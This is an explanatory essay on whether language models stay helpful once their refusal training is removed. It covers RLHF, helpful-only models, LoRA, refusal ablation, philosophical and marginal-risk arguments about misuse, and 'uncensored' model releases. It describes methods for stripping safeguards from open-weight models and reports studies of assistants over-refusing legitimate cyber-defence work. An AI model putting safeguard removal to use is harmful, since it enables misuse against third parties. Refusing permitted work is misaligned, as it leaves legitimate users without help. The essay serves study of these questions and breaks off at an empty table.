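# Does helpfulness survive when harmlessness training is removed from open and fine-tuned language models?

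## How assistants are trained to be helpful and to refuse

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to do what users ask and to refuse requests that could cause harm. Many studies have found that when a model's parameters are public, outsiders can remove most of the refusals and keep most of the usefulness. If so, has the training mainly given people with bad aims a better tool, or would they have managed about as well without it?

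Language models learn to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests late in training, in a stage that takes little compute compared with what comes before it. Developers have often used separate data to teach the two behaviors.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. The training objective does not reward answering questions, so a base model given a question continues the text in some plausible way. The continuation may be an answer, or it may be more questions, as on an exam paper.

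A base model can have the knowledge a request calls for and still fail to provide it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When given a few lines of code and asked what one of the lists was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options with no answer. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the failure, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

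A long prompt partly fixes that. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message, and their models continued in the same manner. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour. This suggests that pretraining text already contains much of what people expect of an assistant, including caution.

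Training works more reliably. Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far fewer examples than pretraining used. About 40 contractors wrote good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies on roughly 13,000 prompts.

Next the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which gives any reply a score *r*. They fitted the scores so that the gap between two replies predicts which one a person would prefer:

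$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a reply that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model kept it from producing odd text that happens to score well. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

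Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Yet supervised and reinforcement training for the largest model together used less than 2 percent as much computing as pretraining. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ask whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only focuses it on part of what it could already do, a question they call "subtle, perhaps ill-defined". If it mostly does the latter, a base model already has more of an assistant's usefulness than its clumsy answers suggest.

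### Two goals, two sets of data

Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They defined a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. A harmless one, in their definition, avoids offensive or discriminatory output, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. Refusal is thus one part of harmlessness, and the part that most later research measures. They also expected helpfulness and harmlessness to conflict when a user wants help with something harmful, because the assistant cannot then serve both the user and everyone else.

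Ouyang and colleagues mostly did not address the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in training. Their contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. They write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their InstructGPT models is that, in most cases, the models follow an instruction even if that could lead to harm. In toxicity tests, better instruction-following made InstructGPT less or more toxic than GPT-3, depending on the instruction. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and much more toxic text when told to be toxic.

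Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained models to be both helpful and harmless, and collected separate data for each goal. Crowdworkers chatted with models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more *harmful* reply, which the researchers treated as the one to avoid. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones. Later batches added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for red-teaming.

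Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted strongly. A reward model trained mainly on data for one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mix of both largely solved this problem, and did so more easily in larger models. Assistants trained only on helpfulness data were far easier to red-team, while those trained on both kinds were still very helpful and much less harmful.

Bai and colleagues also interpreted their training curves as showing that harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness. Early versions of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers think that a bare "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts, since it only requires recognising a harmful request. Their data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had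 always picked the more harmful reply. After the first turn, the models therefore never saw an excellent response to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. This is an interpretation of how one reward scheme behaved, and no experiment in the paper tested how a model stores its refusals. Still, it is an early hint that refusal may be simple to add and perhaps to remove.

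In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) later used the same data to train 54 small reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The harmlessness-only models chose the better reply in just 18 percent of easy instruction-following pairs, compared with 87 percent for the helpfulness-only models and 50 percent for guessing. Models trained for both goals often did worse than those trained for one. Nearly half of the neurons (single units of the network) that the researchers linked to one goal were also linked to the other, and these shared neurons had an outsized influence on the scores. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in a harmlessness-only model lowered its score on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly improved its helpfulness.

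At least in reward models, helpfulness and harmlessness therefore rely on partly separate and partly shared mechanisms. It is unclear how far this applies to chat models, because a reward model only scores text, the models tested here came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues had found that the tension between the two goals eases as models get larger.

### Helpful-only models

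A helpful-only model is an assistant trained to help and never trained to refuse. Laboratories have made such models from the start. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes one use for them, in which researchers first trained purely helpful assistants on human feedback and then added harmlessness in a further stage. Helpful-only models had therefore already shown that helpfulness can exist without refusals. Removal studies show that an outsider with no access to the developer's data can turn a finished assistant into something close to a helpful-only model.

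Developers now keep helpful-only versions mainly to measure how dangerous a model could be. Testers learn little about what a model knows of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them, so they need a version that will try if they want to find the upper limit of its abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a helpful-only version without any safeguards, and reports that outside evaluators receive the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. In a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic treats that result as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets were simulated people.

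### Open weights and cheap retraining

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with identical weights, the numbers (also called parameters) that pretraining and fine-tuning adjust. They differ in the safeguards around the model, which include classifiers, separate programs that screen exchanges and block risky ones. A company can impose these safeguards because the model runs on machines it controls. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a developer that offers its model only through its own interface can restrict uses, monitor for misuse, cut off abusers and limit volume, but that this reduces transparency and gives the developer more power.

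Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the person who runs it decides whether to screen its inputs or outputs with a classifier. The developer's remaining safeguard is the behaviour trained into the weights. Users can change that too, by fine-tuning the model further or by suppressing a direction in its internal activity associated with refusal. Many people publish the altered copies as "uncensored" variants.

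Fine-tuning a large model used to require hardware that few individuals had. Low-rank adaptation changed that. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original table *W* and learns a correction to it, which it builds by multiplying two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 8 columns wide and *A* is 8 rows high, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Their smaller size limits what the correction can express, but it can still make many changes to a model's tone or habits. The user can keep the correction as a separate file or merge it into the weights. Once merged, the altered model has the same structure as the original and needs no extra computation to run.

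### What the tests measure and what they miss

The early papers measured helpfulness and harmlessness by having crowdworkers compare replies and turning the results into win rates. But people disagree about which reply is better. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. Collecting these judgments is also slow and expensive, so most studies of refusal removal rely on automatic measures.

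The simplest of these is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Researchers count refusals by searching for stock phrases or by having another model classify the replies. A low rate does not mean that the model is helpful, since a model so damaged that it writes gibberish also refuses nothing. The rate also does not measure the rest of what Askell and colleagues meant by harmlessness, such as care with consequential advice.

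Graded harmfulness scores are meant to close the first of these gaps. In StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, a judge model notes whether a reply refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is. A refusal scores zero, and a vague answer scores low. Other judges give only a yes or no. The judge in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) decides whether a reply is harmful after considering whether it is offensive, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without due care. This wording closely follows the definition by Askell and colleagues. The two kinds of judge can easily disagree about the same reply, because an offensive answer may be useless to a criminal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that such inconsistent scoring makes results hard to compare across studies. Judges that rate how convincing an answer is also don't check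 whether it would work. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem with human raters, and stopped asking them to mark outputs as "potentially harmful" because this required too much speculation about how the text would be used.

The most common test of usefulness is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. It is a good way to check that an edit has not badly damaged the model, but a poor way to measure whether *helpfulness* has survived. Bai and colleagues found that, on a group of standard tests including MMLU, their larger assistants did better than base models when given only the question, and about the same when also given a few worked examples. With examples in the prompt, then, those tests hardly distinguished assistants from base models. An assistant that keeps its score after harmlessness training is removed may have kept only what it gained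 in pretraining. The multiple-choice format is also far from ordinary use. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of what their customers wanted, against about 57 percent for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

Instruction-following tests come closer to measuring what alignment training adds. IFEval, the best known, consists of about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word. Scoring is therefore inexpensive and doesn't depend on judges' tastes. But the program checks only the form, so a nonsensical reply of the right length can pass.

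If a removal study reports only a low refusal rate and a steady MMLU score, it therefore provides weaker evidence that the model is still helpful than it seems to. The evidence is stronger if the study adds a graded score and an instruction-following test, and stronger still if people or careful judges also compare answers to open-ended tasks.

### Two meanings of "separable"

The claim that helpfulness and harmlessness are separable can mean two things. The technical claim is that someone can remove a given model's refusals without making it less useful. The social claim is that society can have the benefits of alignment training without the added harm that people with bad aims can do because the training made a model more useful to them.

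In the philosophy paper *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss hypothetical future systems that outperform people at virtually every intellectual task. They argue that deliberately misusing such a system seems to require that it be aligned to some degree, since operators cannot carry out a plan with a system that does not reliably do what they want. But they hold that alignment need not raise the risk of misuse in principle, and that the size of the tradeoff between alignment and misuse risk depends on context and needs empirical study. They allow that a milder form of the tradeoff may exist for current models. Ouyang and colleagues had already acknowledged it for their own models, writing that better instruction-following makes models "easier to misuse".

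Even if refusals can be removed from an open-weight model without damaging its other abilities, the harm to society depends on what its users could have done without it. Alignment training has done little harm if a base model with a good prompt, or an ordinary web search, would have served the same person nearly as well, but the harm could be serious if the assistant without refusals makes possible something that was out of reach before. Refusal rates and MMLU scores cannot distinguish these cases because they measure only the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes directly measuring how much a model adds to a user's ability to do harm, which it calls harmful capability uplift, and finds that reports on red-teaming rarely include the comparison this requires.

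## Two arguments about whether alignment training adds to misuse

Researchers disagree about how much alignment training helps people misuse models. Some argue that the training makes a model useful enough to be worth misusing, and that refusals are too easy to remove to offset this. Others argue that the danger comes from the model's underlying capability and the decision to publish its weights. They compare what misusers can do with the model to what they could already do with a search engine or an older model.

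### Alignment as a precondition for misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who set out the first view in detail, call a system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A system can meet this definition while serving someone with terrible aims.

Their first premise is that misuse requires some degree of alignment. Without any alignment, they write, catastrophic misuse seems extremely hard and in many cases perhaps practically impossible. Misuse that involves a long plan is the hardest, because the system has to keep following its operator as the operator's goals change. They call this dynamic alignment, and contrast it with static alignment, where the system's goals match the operator's now but may not later. If the system is very powerful, even a partial match could be enough for a single destructive act.

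Alignment techniques then give would-be misusers what they lack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look mainly at RLHF and related methods, and at representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. They think these techniques make a system predictable and useful, and that many give fine-grained control over what it does. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more likely to pass on hazardous information. Honesty matters because dangerous instructions are of little use if they are wrong.

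Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say harmlessness training offsets the misuse risk that training in helpfulness and honesty adds, but they doubt it offsets it enough. They argue that a system with too little training in helpfulness or honesty is much less dangerous, even if nobody has trained it to be harmless.

The counterweight is also easy to remove. Citing earlier experiments, they write that tiny amounts of further fine-tuning can overwrite the behaviour this kind of training instils, which makes it look like "a shallow behavioral gloss". A misuser's options depend on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it messages can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its refusals. Retraining requires at least a fine-tuning service, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity. They consider publishing the weights the form of deployment most vulnerable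 to catastrophic misuse, because it gives everyone all of these options.

Their conclusion does not follow just from refusals being cheap to remove. As they point out, a technique can fail to prevent misuse without making it more likely than it would be without the technique. The argument works only if training also gives the misuser something that remains after the refusals are gone. They think it does, so they conclude that some influential alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

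The philosopher Simon Friederich reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from the definition of alignment alone. Like Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, he was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical future system. He argued that a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, which gives them enormous power to use for any purpose. He considers the danger permanent because even operators who behave well at first may change their minds or hand over to worse people, and he expects that somebody would eventually abuse the system.

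Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the definition cannot show this without further assumptions. A system is always aligned with some person or group, and Friederich's worry is about the people outside that group, whose interests the system ignores. If the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left out. They find little reassurance in this in practice, because designers or users can apply the same techniques again to replace the system's goals with their own, so even people the original designers meant to include may be at risk.

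By Friederich's definition, a chat model that refuses some of its operator's requests is not completely aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 resists giving harmful answers even when its own designers ask for them. Oddly, then, removing a model's refusals brings it closer to what Friederich calls alignment, with the person who now runs it as its operator.

Developers have acknowledged part of the problem. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described a way to train for harmlessness using feedback from a model instead of human labels. They wrote that such methods make it "easier to train pernicious systems" by lowering the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend. They thought the supervised part might be particularly accessible because it does not require an efficient reinforcement learning setup.

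This admission concerns people who train a harmful model themselves, rather than those who strip the refusals out of a finished assistant. Someone who has a base model and a published method does not need a company's assistant, so a company could keep its assistant private and still have helped that person by publishing the method.

### How far the first argument reaches

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the question "necessarily speculative". They write about AGI, and no current system meets their definition of it. They examine only a few techniques in a young field, and warn that nobody can reliably predict which ones will be common in a few years.

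They also describe several ways in which alignment might not add to misuse. Developers might align a system well enough that it does not try to seize power, but not so closely that an operator could carry out a long plan with it. Developers might also give it goals with a natural end point instead of open-ended ones. Or a highly capable system might have the goal of resisting misuse, and succeed. They see a commercial obstacle to this last option, since few customers want an assistant that resists their requests. Some safety researchers have a different reason to avoid such a system. They want people to be able to correct an AI system's goals from outside, but a system that allows this will also let the wrong person change its goals.

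They see robustness research as a good candidate for easing the tradeoff. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, and does not directly give anyone more control over what that behaviour is. They do not recommend giving up on alignment, because even if alignment techniques always increased misuse risk, those techniques could still be worth using, depending on how much they reduced the risk from systems that nobody controls.

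The first step of the philosophical argument is its weakest when applied to today's language models. The unaligned system in that argument has goals that conflict with its operator's, but an unaligned language model is just a base model, which a long prompt can turn into a rough assistant. Misusing a base model is therefore awkward but possible. How much alignment training adds to misuse depends on how awkward it is, and we can't measure that from the philosophical argument.

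The argument is also weaker for less capable models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung can assume that an AGI could cause a catastrophe because they define it as better than people at everything needed to do so. A current model may lack the knowledge a misuser wants, in which case making it more obedient adds little risk.

### Capability, release and context

Supporters of the second view can accept that refusals are easy to remove and still deny that alignment training is to blame for the misuse that follows. They can first point out that a model learns most of what it knows about chemistry or programming during pretraining.

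Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 against arguments that such research did more harm than good. In a passage quoted in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, he argues that avoiding RLHF would at best create an "overhang". People would underestimate AI systems' abilities for longer, which would slow progress now and speed it up later. Conjecture replies that early progress compounds, and that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher reasoned this way.

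Christiano and Conjecture are arguing about the pace of AI development, not misuse. But the idea of an overhang assumes that much of the capability is already in the model before RLHF. If so, a developer who withholds alignment training has not withheld the capability, and somebody else may draw it out later. The same assumption also gives some support to the first argument, because a developer who publishes a finished assistant has already drawn out the capability for people who would misuse it.

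The case also depends on how a model is released. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that developers of open models can neither withdraw them nor easily monitor how people use them. Users can also remove a model's alignment by fine-tuning it, though Kapoor and colleagues add that similar problems arise when a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model.

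The same alignment training can thus lead to more misuse or less, depending on how the developer releases the model. Training can still be a cause of the harm, along with release. If some harm requires a capable model, published weights, and training that makes the model easy to direct, then each of the three is a cause, and removing any one would prevent the harm.

In March 2024 two of these researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, raised a more basic doubt about whether refusals offer much protection even when nobody tampers with them. Their Normal Tech essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety depends largely on the context in which people use a model, and that a misuser can keep that context from the model.

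Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to open a link or an attachment. The malicious part is the web page or the file, which the model isn't given, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They find the same pattern in biology, where most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about synthetic biology in general. Someone who wants to spread disinformation could likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to put the main defences where attacks arrive, using tools such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

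Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. They say models should refuse to produce AI-generated child sexual abuse material because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as another exception, then withdrew it because a model has no way to determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nudity, and say that developers of closed models, at least, can try to do this in the model itself. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is not useless.

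Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context supports both sides. If an assistant with all its refusals intact will write a persuasive phishing email, then removing the refusals adds little to phishing. But in that case the assistant's helpfulness training has already helped the phisher, so it adds to misuse even without tampering. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this partly because they believe that email filters catch much of the result, but mainly because they judge a model by what it adds to existing risks.

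### What counts as added risk

Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open models as how much these models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. An open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk.

They propose six steps for assessing marginal risk. The first is to identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third are to establish how much of that risk exists without open models and what defences society already has. The fourth is to gather evidence of the risk open models add, and the fifth is to estimate how easily people could defend against it. The last is to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

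Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that on its own it is insufficient evidence that open models have increased the risk. Their finding does not show that the risks are small.

They also worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long used other automated tools, defenders could use AI to find and repair the same flaws, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. But the estimate dates from February 2024 and depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models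 improve. Applying it to later models requires checking those conditions again.

Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for digitally altered intimate images. People had made such images with photo-editing software for years, but open models made it much easier for non-experts to produce images of a specific person. Many of these models can run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so stopping the spread of the models is generally not feasible. They think it is more promising to act against models specially adapted to make these images and against the distribution of the images.

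Their framework measures what the release of a model adds. The first argument is about what alignment training adds, which is a different quantity. The two can be related by writing *H* for the harm that misusers would be expected to do with the tools named in each subscript:

$$H_{\text{stripped}} - H_{\text{existing}} = (H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{existing}}) + (H_{\text{stripped}} - H_{\text{base}})$$

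The left side is the harm added by publishing an assistant whose refusals someone then removes. The first bracket on the right is the harm that a base model alone would have added beyond existing tools. The second bracket is the further harm added by alignment training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misusers do 100 units of harm with existing tools, 110 with a base model and 130 with a stripped assistant. Publishing the assistant then adds 30 units, 20 of them from alignment training.

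The first bracket should not be negative, at least if defenders gain nothing from the model, because a misuser who finds a base model useless can ignore it. The misuse risk that alignment training adds therefore cannot exceed the total on the left, so if the marginal risk of some kind of misuse is low, the added risk is low too. A high marginal risk, however, does not show that alignment training adds much of it. The image models in the second case were dangerous because of what they could draw and how easily people could adapt them, and training a model to follow instructions and refuse some of them played no obvious part. That case supports the second argument even though the marginal risk was considerable.

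The result also depends on what a misuser could do with the base model. If they can train it to follow instructions at home, $H_{\text{base}}$ rises and the company's own training adds less misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are concerned with alignment *techniques*, so they would want to compare the present world with one in which nobody had those techniques, and the difference could be much larger. This choice of comparison may explain some of the disagreement between the two views.

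The existing tools also change over time. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a new model with existing models as well as with older technology, so each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A long series of releases could add up to a large increase in risk even if no single release appears to matter. Conjecture's complaint about small accelerations has the same form. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that marginal risk is enough to decide whether to release a model. Their framework does not cover how to weigh the benefits of release against the risks, or dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

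### The paradox of clean removal

If removing an assistant's refusals always left it no more useful than its base model, a company could publish the weights with some confidence. Honest users would get a helpful assistant, while anyone who removed the safeguards would get roughly what the base model offers. Society would get the benefits of alignment training without adding much misuse, because nobody could separate the model's helpfulness from its harmlessness.

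If refusals can be removed from a model without affecting anything else, then publishing a helpful, harmless assistant also means publishing a helpful one without the harmlessness, since anyone can turn the first into the second. The more cleanly refusals can be removed from a model's weights, the harder it is for society to give users the benefits of alignment training without also helping some of them misuse the model.

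A rough formula shows what the paradox depends on:

$$\text{misuse cost} \approx s \times G$$

Here *s* is the share of the usefulness gained in alignment training that survives the removal of refusals, from 0 to 1. *G* is the extra harm that misusers could do, compared with using a base model, if all of that usefulness survived. Clean removal means that *s* is close to 1, so the added harm from misuse is close to *G*, even if *G* is close to zero. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument holds only if both *s* and *G* are substantial. The second argument requires only that *G* is small, so its supporters can accept every finding about how easily refusals can be removed.

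The formula covers only requests that the assistant would have refused. If a request looks innocent, such as one for an email with a link in it, the misuser gets the full benefit of the helpfulness training without removing the harmlessness training. The formula also assumes that people can alter the model, so the paradox mainly concerns open-weight models and closed ones that customers can retrain.

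Developers have tried to reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, so that a model refuses what it should and is otherwise no less useful. If training can add refusals without affecting anything else, outsiders might be able to remove them just as selectively. If so, reducing the conflict would also make it easier to strip out refusals while keeping the model useful. But a model that refuses appropriately and remains useful does not prove that its refusals are easy to remove, and developers might find training that preserves usefulness and makes refusals hard to remove.

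### The facts in dispute

The two arguments part on five questions of fact.

The first argument holds only if a model keeps most of its usefulness after someone removes its refusals, and researchers have often reported that it does. But the argument depends specifically on the usefulness that alignment training added, such as the ability to understand a vague request and carry it through, and knowledge tests barely measure that.

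It is unclear why a model can lose its refusals and remain helpful. If refusals depend on a small and distinct part of the model's internal activity, this may remain true of the assistants developers build. But if it results from how developers currently teach refusal, other training methods could change it, and the tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe would be less fundamental than they suspect.

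Describing harmlessness training as an easily removed counterweight to helpfulness assumes that harmlessness is more fragile. But both may be fragile, and people who alter models may target only the one they dislike. Someone who wanted a useless but harmless assistant might find it just as easy to make. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need experiments in which nobody is trying to keep the model useful.

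If developers could make refusals harder to remove, *s* would fall and the assistant would stay as useful to honest users. A company could then publish weights with less harm from misuse. Without durable refusals, a company that wants to limit the misuse of a dangerous ability has to remove the ability or keep the weights private.

The size of *G* depends on what misusers would have without alignment training, and the second argument depends on this more than on anything else. Besides a well-prompted base model or a web search, the alternatives to a stripped assistant include a base model trained at home and a closed assistant that still answers innocent-looking questions. The answer may well differ between a scam email and a biological weapon, where obtaining materials and working safely in a laboratory can be harder than finding the information.

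## The case for models without refusals, and how widely they are used

In both arguments about misuse, refusals are a protection, strong or weak. People who publish and use uncensored variants of open-weight models mostly see refusals as a fault. When a model declines an honest request, the user loses something, and a count of misuse doesn't include that loss.

### Norms, honest work and ownership

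The developer Eric Hartford made an early case for models without refusals in *Uncensored Models* (2023). He accepts that a popular public chatbot should resist answering dangerous questions and calls OpenAI's alignment "pretty good" for general purposes, but he objects to having no alternative to it.

Hartford objects first to the norms built into open assistants. Many at the time had learned from ChatGPT's answers, so they had picked up its refusals, along with what he regards as the outlook of American popular culture and a progressive political bias. He thinks every country, party and religion should be able to have its own model. He also argues that refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who do terrible things, adults may want erotic role-play, and being curious about how a bomb works is very different from building one. He believes a model running on his computer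 should do what he wants, as his car and toaster do, and that he is responsible for the result. Finally, he argues that people who want to build their own limits into a model need to start with one that follows instructions and doesn't already have someone else's limits.

That last argument resembles Anthropic's early practice of adding harmlessness to a helpful-only assistant. But Anthropic controls who gets its helpful-only models, while Hartford wants everyone to be able to start from a model without refusals.

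The argument about norms is strongest for political censorship. In November 2026 the Texas laboratory Nous Research retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to answer questions about events such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. In Nous's own evaluation, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22 to 1 percent, about the level of the Western models it tested. It is hard to call that a loss of safety. Yet Nous describes its aim as reinforcing "Western values", so it replaced one set of norms with another. Hartford hoped people would do this, but people with much worse values can do it too.

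Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote a free program that automates refusal ablation, also called abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity behind a model's refusals. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report by the US broadcaster NPR, he objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He believes that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He compares a model to a search engine and believes criminal use comes with any tool.

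The ownership argument works best when the user bears the consequences. It does little to justify answering a request that would harm someone else. Hartford's answer is that users are responsible for what they do, but that only helps if someone can identify them afterwards. Owning the computer also doesn't give a user full control of a model that a stranger has altered. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that in November 2026 a security researcher who had scanned more than three million Hugging Face repositories found malware, some of it able to steal saved passwords, in five uncensored models.

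In September 2026 a Palo Alto startup began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with many of the usual safeguards removed. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, likely customers include developers annoyed by cautious assistants, many of whom complained in June that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder says the service lets defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Some security firms find such models valuable for testing defences, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

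A spokesperson for the company told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. So the company agrees with the large laboratories that a model should refuse some things, but disagrees about which ones. It had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it relies largely on its customers being the defenders it intends to serve.

### What refusals cost defenders

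Security work is a good test of the claim that refusals block honest users, because people who defend computer systems have to use the same words as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The answers came from three models released in 2024.

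The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent. The rate varied by task, from zero for reading logs to 34.3 percent for analysing malware and 43.8 percent for hardening a system, which means closing off its weak points. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals.

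The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 percent of the rest. Saying that the work was authorised also seemed to increase refusals: the models refused 21.8 percent of prompts that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. These comparisons are between different prompts, and students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive. But the researchers also reworded the prompts to leave the statement out, and refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, which is better evidence that the statement itself increased refusals.

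Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can use models without safeguards. They worry most about automated defensive agents, which may be unable to rephrase a refused request as a person would. This is probably security firms' best argument, but it also counts against publishing uncensored variants, since these are one reason attackers don't face refusals. Publishing more of them helps the defenders who adopt them but puts those whose employers require a safeguarded model at a greater disadvantage.

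The study also doesn't make much of a case for removing refusals from open models in particular. Llama, the only one of the three models whose weights outsiders can alter, refused least. A student frustrated by Claude could have switched to an unmodified Llama and met about a third as many refusals. Campbell and colleagues recommend training models on their mistaken refusals and giving them more of the conversation to judge intent from. They did not test whether the answers students received were good.

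### Fewer refusals and correct answers

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Refusal* by comparing two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, each with a public copy whose refusals had already been ablated. Comparing copies of the same model avoids a common problem in this research, where the cautious and permissive models also differ in size and training.

The tasks were judging whether code was vulnerable, naming the type of weakness, finding the faulty line, and writing a repair. Some prompts used ordinary code-review language, some added that the user had permission to inspect the code, and some used professional security terms. The table gives the share of correct answers across all three wordings. Li and colleagues tested only Gemma on the last two tasks.

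| Task | Gemma, original | Gemma, ablated | Qwen, original | Qwen, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
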